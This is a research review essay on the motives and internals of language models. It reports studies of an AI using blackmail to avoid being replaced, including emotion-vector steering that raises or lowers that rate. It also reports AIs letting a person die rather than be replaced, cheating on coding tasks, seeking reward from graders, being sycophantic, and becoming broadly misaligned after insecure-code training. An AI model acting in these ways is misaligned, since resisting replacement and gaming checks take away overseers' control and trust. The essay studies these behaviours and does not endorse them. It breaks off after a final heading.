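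Another experiment is harder to interpret. The researchers wrote a user message saying that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would get a dice problem if a coin came up heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it came up tails. They had the model predict how the user's message would continue, and it gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. The preference for the more agreeable task appeared in many of the 50 variants, while the base model gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances on average.

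The Assistant's preferences apparently affected a prediction about someone else's coin, even though the Assistant was not speaking. The model itself may have acquired those preferences. Alternatively, the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, or post-training may have made the model more likely to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. The result shows that post-training changed more than the Assistant's lines, but not which of these mechanisms is responsible.

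### Emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues, also at Anthropic, looked for the representations behind Claude's apparent emotions. They listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion. They then ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations at one layer, starting from the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. If *m*(*e*) is the average for emotion *e*, the "emotion vector" is

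*v*(*e*) = *m*(*e*) − (average of *m* over all 171 emotions)

The subtraction removes what all the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text.

The vectors respond to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking Tylenol and feeling great. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in later layers, although the rest of the cheerful message stayed the same.

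The arrangement of the vectors also resembles human ratings of emotions. The direction in which the vectors vary most runs from unpleasant to pleasant and correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of pleasantness. The next runs roughly from calm to intense and correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since a much simpler program might recover the same pattern from the stories. The resemblance shows that the model has learned content, namely how emotions relate to each other, but it is little evidence of how they work.

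### Steering preferences and blackmail

To see whether the vectors affect what the model prefers, the researchers made it choose between pairs of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that scores *d* points more than another wins with probability

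1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

An activity that the model had chosen over another half the time would therefore be chosen about 77% of the time after the first kind of steering and 15% after the second.

The vectors also affect more serious choices. In one fictional scenario, Claude works as an email assistant at a company and learns that an executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of tests like this. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross note in their commentary *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 0%.

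Anger had a less regular effect. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that moderate steering with "anger" increased blackmail, but stronger steering made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

These vectors influence the model's decisions as well as its tone, and their effects are not always visible in the text. On programming tasks that the model could not solve honestly, suppressing the "calm" vector led to more cheating, along with outbursts in capital letters. Steering with the "desperate" vector increased cheating just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes stayed composed. The "desperate" vector also became more active without steering when the model decided on blackmail, which makes it less likely that the effect is only an artifact of steering.

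### Do the vectors work like human emotions?

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and say they may work quite differently from human ones. They don't claim that Claude feels anything. One difference they found is that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text. If Claude writes a story about a frightened child, the vectors track the child's fear and may return to the Assistant's own reactions afterwards. The researchers found no lasting activity that stores the Assistant's mood, though attention can retrieve earlier emotional content when needed.

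Goldenberg and Gross think the word "functional" goes too far. They argue that emotions interpret a situation in light of a person's concerns and reorganize how the person processes everything else. Fear, for instance, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and it lasts long enough to shape a whole episode. Goldenberg and Gross find partial evidence of such interpretation in Claude, but consider the reorganization unproven at best, since every forward pass has the same fixed structure.

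They also point out that brain activity during an emotion such as fear varies between people and occasions, so they think a single consistent "fear" vector looks more like the concept of fear than the state. This argument is weaker than the one about reorganization, because averaging over 1,200 stories will produce one vector per emotion even if the individual cases vary widely. But the experiments mostly measured what Claude wrote and chose. Researchers could test the reorganization argument by checking whether the "afraid" vector changes what attention heads attend to, or makes a model reason more briefly before it acts.

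The content of these emotions seems to come mostly from pretraining. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes detect emotion as well in base models as in instruction-tuned ones, which supports the idea that post-training adjusts emotional representations rather than creating them. In Sonnet 4.5, post-training made the representations of "broody" and "reflective" more active and "enthusiastic" less active. The mechanism is at most partly human-like. A representation of desperation makes drastic action more likely, as desperation does in people, but the model has no body and apparently no lasting emotional state.

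### Blackmail from stories

The emotion experiments do not explain why a helpful assistant would consider blackmail. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this question in the earlier Claude 4 models in *Teaching Claude Why*. They concluded that safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so in a dramatic scenario with tools and secrets the model fell back on what it had learned from fiction about how AIs behave. They favored this explanation over the possibility that rewards had accidentally encouraged the behavior.

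One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A base model trained on stories in which AIs behave well, without any focus on blackmail, also misbehaved less after further training. In a larger experiment that added documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

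Stories about good behavior might reduce harmful behavior whatever its cause, so their success doesn't prove that the behavior came from text. But the effect of the name is hard to explain by rewards alone, and together these results are fairly good evidence that a model can learn a harmful pattern of behavior from text. They show what the character does, but not whether anything like a fear of being replaced causes it.

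### Goblins from a reward

Rewards can also produce traits nobody intended. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses, and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality with instructions to be playful. This personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so goblins came up about 78 times as often in its responses as in others.

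The instruction to be playful was only part of the cause. OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with a reward, and in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, that reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. The reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the instruction. Some of the answers that mentioned goblins also became training examples for later models, which reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

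The model learned about goblins and playful nerds from human text, but the reward determined how often it mentioned goblins. The spread of these mentions to other settings fits the persona selection model fairly well, since rewarding a style in one setting could change the Assistant's character in others. It also fits a simpler explanation, that training makes a word more likely everywhere. OpenAI's data can't distinguish these explanations, and a verbal habit need not involve a motive at all. The case shows that rewards can add content that nobody would have expected from the developers or from most human writing.

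### Can heavy training distort the character?

Several critics of the persona selection model think that large amounts of reinforcement learning will turn the Assistant into something unlike any character in the text. One reader of the post suggested that training on long, difficult tasks could gradually narrow what the model treats as dishonest, so that a convenient phrase no longer counts as a lie. It could also change how the Assistant weighs honesty against finishing a task. Gathering resources or impressing people might start as a way to help users and become a goal in itself, because working out the reason each time takes computation that training tends to remove.

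In that account, the Assistant remains but changes beyond recognition. One of the post's authors compared this to the forelimbs of mammals, which share an ancestral structure but now differ greatly. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* goes further and argues that strong reinforcement learning favors any strategy that earns reward, whether or not a human-like character would use it.

Marks and colleagues accept that a model could acquire goal-directed behavior without any persona, since networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from rewards alone. They expect training to adapt existing characters because that is easier than building new machinery, but they think this argument may weaken as post-training grows. Post-training expanded substantially during 2025, and in their experience the persona theory did not become less useful.

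Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, provide some of the most direct evidence of a motive that grows with reward. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents which stated that the program grading its work preferred one coding style, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The "grader gap" for a style is

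gap = (how often the model uses it when the grader prefers it) − (how often it does so when the other authority prefers it)

A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero. The gap tended to grow from early to late versions, while the model's preferences between the other authorities changed much less. In two tests of honesty, whether the model believed the grader rewarded honesty also affected the late version's behavior far more than the early version's.

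These results show that reinforcement learning can change what a model's behavior is sensitive to, which is closer to a motive than a fondness for goblins is. The mechanism is still uncertain. Human writing includes many students who write what the examiner wants to read, so rewards might have selected that kind of character, or they might have built a new tendency that belongs to no character. Both explanations predict the gap in behavior that Højmark and colleagues measured, so their results don't distinguish between them.

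The training text may also lack a suitable character for a superintelligent model. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model as roughly true but points out that no text records how a real superintelligent AI behaves. A model trained to that level would have to extrapolate from the Assistant character it had learned, and the result might not have the values people want. Fiction does contain superintelligent characters, but human writers could only guess at how such a system would behave.

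## Do systems with the same outputs but different internals diverge in new situations?

Whether a model's apparent motives would hold in unfamiliar situations depends partly on whether systems that behave alike in training but work differently inside will go on behaving alike elsewhere. Sometimes they will. Two correct methods of addition give the same answer to every sum, however different their steps. If one system computes a function *f* and another computes *g*, and they agree on every training input, they will diverge in a new situation only if it contains an input *x* for which

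*f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*)

Different internals make such inputs possible but do not guarantee that any exist.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by taking each pixel's position and returning its color. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and picked the ones they liked, and the site made altered copies of the networks that drew them for the next round.

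Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, took a Picbreeder network that draws a skull. They used gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, to teach a second network of the same design, which started with random parameters, to draw the same picture. The two skulls looked identical.

Since the only input is a position, the researchers could also draw every neuron's activity as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and different neurons corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network showed no such symmetry until its final layer. Kumar and colleagues call its internals a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network stores one piece of information, such as the shape shared by both halves of the face, in several unconnected places.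 It is entangled because parts that should be independent affect each other.

The networks also responded differently when the researchers varied one parameter at a time. Some changes to the Picbreeder network made the skull open its mouth or wink, while changes to the trained network distorted the picture. The contrast remained when the researchers changed many parameters at once in random directions.

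Both networks return the same color for every pixel, so no input within the picture could distinguish them. The experiment shows what happens when a network changes, which is more relevant to further training than to new inputs. The comparison may also favor Picbreeder. Its visitors kept choosing among altered copies, so networks that changed in sensible ways probably left more descendants, whereas gradient descent never selected for this.

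Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models have fractured representations too. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but three times gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. It may have used separate procedures for different objects, although a single unreliable procedure could also make this mistake. GPT-4 gets such questions right, but the researchers point out that it may have either merged the procedures or just learned enough of them to cover the common cases.

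### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation later explained the ellipses and applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

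They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect (*R*² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to give the force between a planet and its sun, which according to Newton is

*F* = *G* *m*₁ *m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A model that already used this law should need few examples to learn the new task. But when the researchers gave it the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits, it predicted the rest poorly.

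They also trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described its answers. Five samples produced five different laws, all of them wrong. One was

*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁))

which ignores distance altogether. As a control, the researchers gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities. It recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the examples contained enough information.

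But the control had an advantage. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the transformer could not infer that mass from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the training data. They also got poor results with pairs of bodies of similar mass.

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest why accurate prediction can leave such gaps. Researchers trained models to predict legal moves, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Learning to predict legal moves had never required the models to tell such boards apart.

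The orbit model may also have failed partly because of how Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so the model had to learn which tokens stood for neighboring places. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the model had learned this only roughly. They trained new transformers on exact coordinates and varied how many past positions the models could see. The table shows how accurately a linear probe recovered two kinds of information from the models' activations (*R*²).

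| Past positions visible | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |

Given 100 positions of a planet, the models apparently fitted an ellipse and continued it, while with only 2 they calculated something close to Newton's force. The ellipse method predicted orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the force method would work in situations very unlike the training data, but they did not test this. A planet that a passing star had pulled off its ellipse would be a good test.

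The orbit model could predict new orbits of the familiar kind, but it failed when it had to learn a new task. A method that differs from Newton's can work well for years if people use it only for those predictions.

### The agent that ignored the coin

An agent can also learn a goal that matches the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with the video game CoinRun, in which the agent has to avoid enemies and obstacles and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

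The researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. To distinguish this from plain incompetence, they compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal, *p*(goal), with how probable it would be if it were following an arbitrary routine, *p*(routine). If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the path is goal-directed is

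*p*(goal) / [*p*(goal) + *p*(routine)]

In a simple grid world, this was over 99.9% for a path to the place where the goal used to be, and about 7% for a path that followed memorized moves and got stuck when the starting point changed.

In CoinRun's training levels, running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels was enough to make the agent reach it far more often in new levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level enabled an agent to find them anywhere.

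Looking inside the agent gave a misleading picture of its goal. The agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was there. Those estimates alone would suggest that the agent would stop at the wall, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it all 114 times it got there.

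### Insecure code and broad misbehavior

Training a language model to misbehave in one narrow way can change its behavior in unrelated situations. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also claimed that AIs should enslave humans, and suggested that a bored user look for expired medicines to take. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

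Other training data can have the same effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a high rate of misaligned answers from a Llama model trained on risky financial advice.

| Model | Further training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | About 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 0% |
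| Llama 3.3 70B | Risky financial advice | 40.7% |

Betley and colleagues found almost no misaligned answers in weaker models. The rate also depended on the questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Several controls help identify the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but did not show the same broad misbehavior. The most informative control used the same insecure code as training data, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. This model did not become broadly misaligned either. Two models had therefore learned to produce the same code, but only one gave malicious advice about other things.

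The models trained on insecure code misbehave in scattered ways that serve no obvious goal, unlike the CoinRun agent, which competently pursued one wrong goal.

Further training can hide misalignment without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o that was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, much like the original GPT-4o. When the prompt resembled the insecure-code training, however, it diverged from the original and still showed substantial misalignment on two of the eight questions.

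### Does the misbehavior follow human ideas of character?

The control with the security class suggests that the training made GPT-4o more likely to produce an untrustworthy persona. Someone who secretly puts flaws into other people's code is probably untrustworthy in other ways, while a teacher who writes flawed code for students is not. If the training had this effect, we would expect the misbehavior to spread when the flaws are secret but not when they are for a class.

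Studies of the models' internals also support this explanation. Betley and colleagues cite a study that found that training on tasks such as insecure code strengthens a "toxic persona" feature, which then activates on unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that, in a Qwen model, the directions that carry the broad misbehavior existed before the harmful training.

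Other results fit the idea of a character less well. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers formatted as Python code, misaligned answers became more common in all the models trained on insecure code. A person's character wouldn't normally depend on the format of a reply. The kind of misbehavior also varies with the training data. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while bad advice produces models that recommend harmful things. These could be different characters, or the models could be generalizing from the training data in a way that involves no character.

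One alternative explanation is that features share neurons, so strengthening one also strengthens others. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites evidence that correlations in the training data determine which features interfere with each other. If so, the explanations are hard to tell apart, because different kinds of malice often occur together in human writing, and overlapping features could produce what looks like a malicious character.

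*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* considers the cause unresolved, because researchers have tested the rival explanations on different models and data. The spread seems to follow human associations to some extent, so it is partly predictable. This pattern is weaker evidence that the model infers what kind of person would write such code.

### When do internals predict behavior?

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested directly whether researchers can predict a model's behavior on new inputs from its activations on familiar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject sequences of brackets. Let *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first *j*, and let *n* be the length of the sequence. Two rules fit the training data perfectly:

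Equal count: *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*)

Nesting: *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*), and *o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*) for every *j*

The sequence "(())" satisfies both rules and "(()" satisfies neither. The sequence ")(" satisfies only the equal-count rule, and the training data contained no such sequences.

Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of sequence. On the new kind, some models followed the nesting rule and others the equal-count rule. Among models with two or three layers, which rule a model followed depended partly on its random starting parameters. A few one-layer models classified the new sequences by their first bracket alone, although they did not use this rule on familiar ones. The first-bracket rule may have been left over from an early stage of training.

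The models' attention patterns on familiar sequences helped to predict which rule they would follow. Models with attention heads that tracked where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones were more likely to apply the nesting rule. When the researchers replaced the attention patterns with uniform attention, models with one type of these heads followed the rule less often, as expected. Models with another type followed it more often, which suggests that those heads had been interfering with the rule even though their presence predicted it.

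Models with different types of head also followed the same nesting rule on new sequences, so their different internals did not lead to different behavior in this case. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) similarly shows that many attention patterns can solve bracket problems almost perfectly. The Clock and the Pizza, if they really are two algorithms, also reach the same sums in different ways.

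A model's internals are therefore most useful for predicting divergence when they reveal a rule that gives the wrong answer on inputs missing from training. Researchers who proposed that some models look only one digit ahead for a carry correctly predicted which sums would cause trouble. If two models carry out the same rule with different parts, there is no reason to expect them to diverge as long as both parts stay reliable. That condition matters because, in Li and colleagues' models, uniform attention lowered accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.6% on average but had substantial effects on new ones.

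How human a method looks is a poor guide to where it will fail. Running to the right is easy to understand, but it failed as soon as the coin moved. The unfamiliar method of adding on circles can work for any two numbers within the circles' range.

Li and colleagues knew the candidate rules in advance and could compare hundreds of small models. Someone studying a large language model usually has only a few versions of it and no complete list of the rules it might have learned.

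## Do unfamiliar mechanisms imply unfamiliar values?

Language models do some ordinary tasks by methods that people probably do not use, and some writers treat this as a warning about values. If a model can reach the right sum without adding as people do, it might also produce kind sentences without anything like human kindness behind them. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models match human outputs by means that differ from human ones.
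2. A model gets whatever values it has from the same training that gave it those means.
3. That training checks only outputs, and several different motives can produce the same outputs.
4. Therefore, a model's values probably match human values only in the kinds of situation that training checked.

No source gives the argument in exactly this form. Its parts come from writers with different aims, some of whom would reject the conclusion.

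### Where the premises come from

The 2023 post *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* defends only the first premise. It mainly argues that a system can predict something well without working like the thing it predicts. For example, a person can work out in their head what a short Python program will print without translating it into machine code the way a computer does. Similar errors are also weak evidence of similar thinking, because there are many ways to get an answer wrong. If a model and a distracted person are about equally good at a task, some of their mistakes will look alike.

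The post makes no claim about values. It covers only the prediction of the next few tokens and excludes models that write out their reasoning. Its conclusion, that human-like outputs do not imply human-like cognition, is weaker than the first premise. Establishing the premise requires evidence from inside models. So far, that evidence supports it for parts of some tasks, such as how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the tens digit of a sum.

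Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute link the unfamiliar mechanisms inside AIs to unfamiliar motives. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that current methods would give a superintelligent AI goals so unlike ours that pursuing them would kill everyone. In the book's online supplement, they distinguish the machinery needed to be one person from the machinery needed to predict many people. Under the question *Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, they add that training reinforces whatever patterns work well, whether or not people use them.

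Yudkowsky and Soares make the step to motives on the supplement page *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, where they call bizarre drives a special case of "strikingly inhuman psychologies". They refer readers to the book's discussion of "SolidGoldMagikarp", but glitch tokens are poor support for this because they mostly reflect missing training. On the same page, they state the third premise, that modern methods can only really train for "nice surface behavior".

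Most of the case for alien motives in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rests on an analogy with evolution, which AI Frontiers explains in its 2025 summary of the book. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because it led them to energy-rich food. People now satisfy that taste with sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy. An AI trained to win human approval might likewise acquire a drive that leads to approval only during training. Given more power, it might satisfy that drive by drugging people so that they express happiness, or in some way that has nothing to do with people.

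The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, breaks the book's argument into steps. The first is that current techniques produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives. The next is that such AIs most want a world that is almost worthless to humans. The last is that a superintelligent AI could take over and get what it wants, so building one leads to that world. Only the first step concerns the link between mechanism and values, and the others could fail even if it is true.

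### Six cases of bad behavior

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book's main chapter on misalignment offers "effectively zero empirical research" to show that current training produces alien motives. The three are co-founders of the AI company Mechanize, and they wrote the essay in reply to critics of their work. They consider the closest thing to evidence to be a list of six cases in the supplement:

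- An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and attempted blackmail.
- Several models chose, in a fictional scenario, to let a person die rather than be replaced.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks.
- xAI's Grok praised Nazism and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots encouraged some users' delusions.

Yudkowsky and Soares say these cases look the way a theory of alien drives would predict. Barnett and colleagues reply that every case is "distinctly human", and point out that Hitler was a real person. They add that such behavior is rare in models, as it is in people.

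They are right about the content. People blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Claude's blackmail probably came at least partly from stories about AIs. But blackmail is useful to almost any agent that wants something and has leverage, so we can infer little about the motive from the act. The six cases fit either theory, and neither side says in advance which behavior would be evidence against its theory.

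The supplement also lists odder behavior, which Barnett and colleagues do not discuss. Models left to talk to each other can drift into gibberish. GPT-5 wrote contorted prose that other models took for good writing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. Most of these cases suggest odd taste or poor judgment. In the Minecraft case, the model pursued an apparently ordinary aim in an absurd way.

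Carlsmith complains that people who worry about alignment often count bad incidents as evidence that it is hard without counting the many uneventful conversations as evidence that it is easy. Carlsmith has not yet seen a model go seriously wrong in pursuit of an especially strange goal. Models that deceive people or resist shutdown mostly seem to be trying to finish a task, be helpful or survive. Even so, Carlsmith finds some models' written reasoning creepy and thinks their motives might well turn out to be quite alien if we fully understood them.

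Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model's friendliness in uneventful conversations is weak evidence about its values, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues think the same reasoning would make us suspect a coworker who brings homemade cookies of planning to poison the office, since many motives could lead someone to share food. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who merely counts possible motives. But we trust the coworker because we know a lot about people, and the dispute is over whether that knowledge applies to models.

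Human-like motives alone would not be reassuring. One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay pointed out that a single person with superhuman intelligence could also be a disaster, because people's preferences differ and are often selfish.

### Knowing what people value

Another reply is to deny the first premise. In the comments on *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, a reader listed more than a dozen studies comparing models with brains and argued that they are evidence against models being very alien. The post's author answered that the studies concern the parts of the brain that process language, while the post was about human cognition as a whole. Some of the listed studies are now weaker evidence, because simple properties of the text turned out to explain much of the match they found.

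Even if a language model's representations perfectly matched a person's, the two could still have different values. They could agree about every fact, including facts about what people value, and want different things. Similarly, a burglar and a security guard may have the same mental map of a bank but different goals.

Shared concepts could still make shared values more likely. Carlsmith points out that evolution could not have given early humans the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. By contrast, a language model learns what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean before developers shape its behavior, so later training can give it goals based on those concepts. The evidence that post-training reuses characters the model learned from text fits this account.

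In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that human training data makes a model more likely to care about human concepts, but say that "this doesn't help much". They compare it to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, which improves the odds enormously but leaves them hopeless. The comparison shows that a large improvement can fall short, but it assumes without argument that the odds start out as bad as the monkeys'. Training does not pick values at random, because no amount of random picking would produce the fairly reliable assistants that exist.

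*IABIED Book Review* identifies the same assumption behind the book's confidence. People who know nothing about a lottery's winning number can still be sure that their ticket will lose, because almost all tickets do. This reasoning works because every number has the same chance of winning. To apply it to a trained model, someone would have to show that training is roughly as likely to produce any given good motive as any given bad one.

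Barnett and colleagues think training guides values much better than evolution did. Evolution could act only on genes, which contain nothing that a person learns, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts every parameter of a network. They compare training to upbringing, since someone raised where everybody considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very likely think so too.

But upbringing works on a child who already has a lot in common with the parents. In *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the examples of love, humor and anger at being shoved. A model's only such starting point is what it learned from text. The analogy also assumes that the learner comes to hold the view, rather than learning when to express it. At home, a child who only wanted to avoid disapproval would condemn moneylending as firmly as a child who believed it was wrong.

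### Sums have an answer key

Arithmetic gives only limited support for the conclusion about values. The answer to a sum does not depend on anyone's opinion, so a strange method of adding is harmless as long as its results are correct.

Two systems that make the same moral judgments in training may still disagree about a new dilemma, because no outside fact forces them to agree. Differences between their mechanisms that would not matter in arithmetic could therefore matter for their values. In an interview with Imbue, the AI researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell contrasts predicting an image, where each pixel is either right or wrong, with judging how a system ought to behave, which requires asking what the people who built the system want.

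This makes values riskier than sums, but it does not show that an unusual way of adding is a sign of unusual values. People also add in different ways, and nobody judges their character by it. The comparison has limits, because people who add differently still have similar brains and bodies, which partly shape their motives. It shows that methods of calculation can vary without values varying, but not that a system with an entirely different history would share our values.

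Human-like dispositions could also run on unfamiliar machinery. Carlsmith argues that we should compare a model's overall pattern of behavior with a human's, since human behavior also comes from a tangle of heuristics. Showing that the model's circuits work differently from a brain's is not enough. Block similarly allowed that his imagined Martians could be intelligent even though quite different internal processes produce their human-like behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a model can switch characters, so the pattern shown by one character may be misleading. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they say that what matters is the machinery "that picks which mask to put forward".

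Odd behavior can also come from an ordinary human convention applied in the wrong place. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, another page of the supplement, describes how researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, investigated why Llama 3.1 8B answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Some of the most active parts of the model usually responded to dates, the September 11 attacks or Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model gave the right answer.

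### Two choosers that agree in training

The third premise does not need any strange machinery. Suppose a company trains two AI tutors to comment on students' calculations, and every calculation contains one mistake. The first tutor, Helper, wants students to learn, so it always points out the mistake. The second, Pleaser, wants high ratings. Students give a correction 6 out of 10. They give praise 10 if they do not notice the mistake and 0 if they do. If a student notices it with probability *c*, praise earns an average of

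10 × (1 − *c*)

Pleaser therefore prefers praise whenever *c* is below 0.4. Training uses only advanced students, who usually notice.

| Student | *c* | Rating for correction | Average rating for praise | Helper | Pleaser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, in training | 0.95 | 6 | 0.5 | Corrects | Corrects |
| Final-year student, in training | 0.7 | 6 | 3 | Corrects | Corrects |
| Beginner, after training | 0.1 | 6 | 9 | Corrects | Praises |

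The tutors behave the same way in every training case but differently once a beginner arrives. The example doesn't depend on how they calculate. Both could use number circles, or both could be people, and most readers have probably met a teacher of each kind.

*IABIED Book Review* calls this problem unidentifiability. The CoinRun agent's training, for example, would have suited an agent that wanted to touch something yellow or something round just as well as one that wanted the coin. Evidence changes the odds between two motives according to

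*P*(Pleaser | *D*) / *P*(Helper | *D*) = [*P*(Pleaser) / *P*(Helper)] × [*P*(*D* | Pleaser) / *P*(*D* | Helper)]

where *D* is the tutor's behavior in training and *P*(Pleaser) measures how readily this kind of training produces a Pleaser. Both tutors would behave in the same way, so the last ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they started. A million more engineers would not change them. A few beginners would, if an expert checked the tutor's comments before anyone rated them.

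Harmless training data can also give a model a motive that nobody intended. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), the researcher Owain Evans describes a model that began to identify as Hitler after it was trained on his innocent preferences, such as his favorite soup or composer. A thorough safety check of the data would have found nothing wrong. The training did not specify a motive, and the one the model acquired came from a human character.

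Asking a model for its reasons helps only a little. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports on models trained to follow a written constitution that favored American products. The motivation given for the rules changed how the models explained their choices. One explanation for choosing American cheese was that a rule required it, and another was that it kept money and jobs in America. Models with those two motives might disagree about an American brand made abroad. But an explanation is also an output, and a model can learn to give one that does not match its process, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it said it added numbers by carrying.

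### Moral judgments on familiar and altered questions

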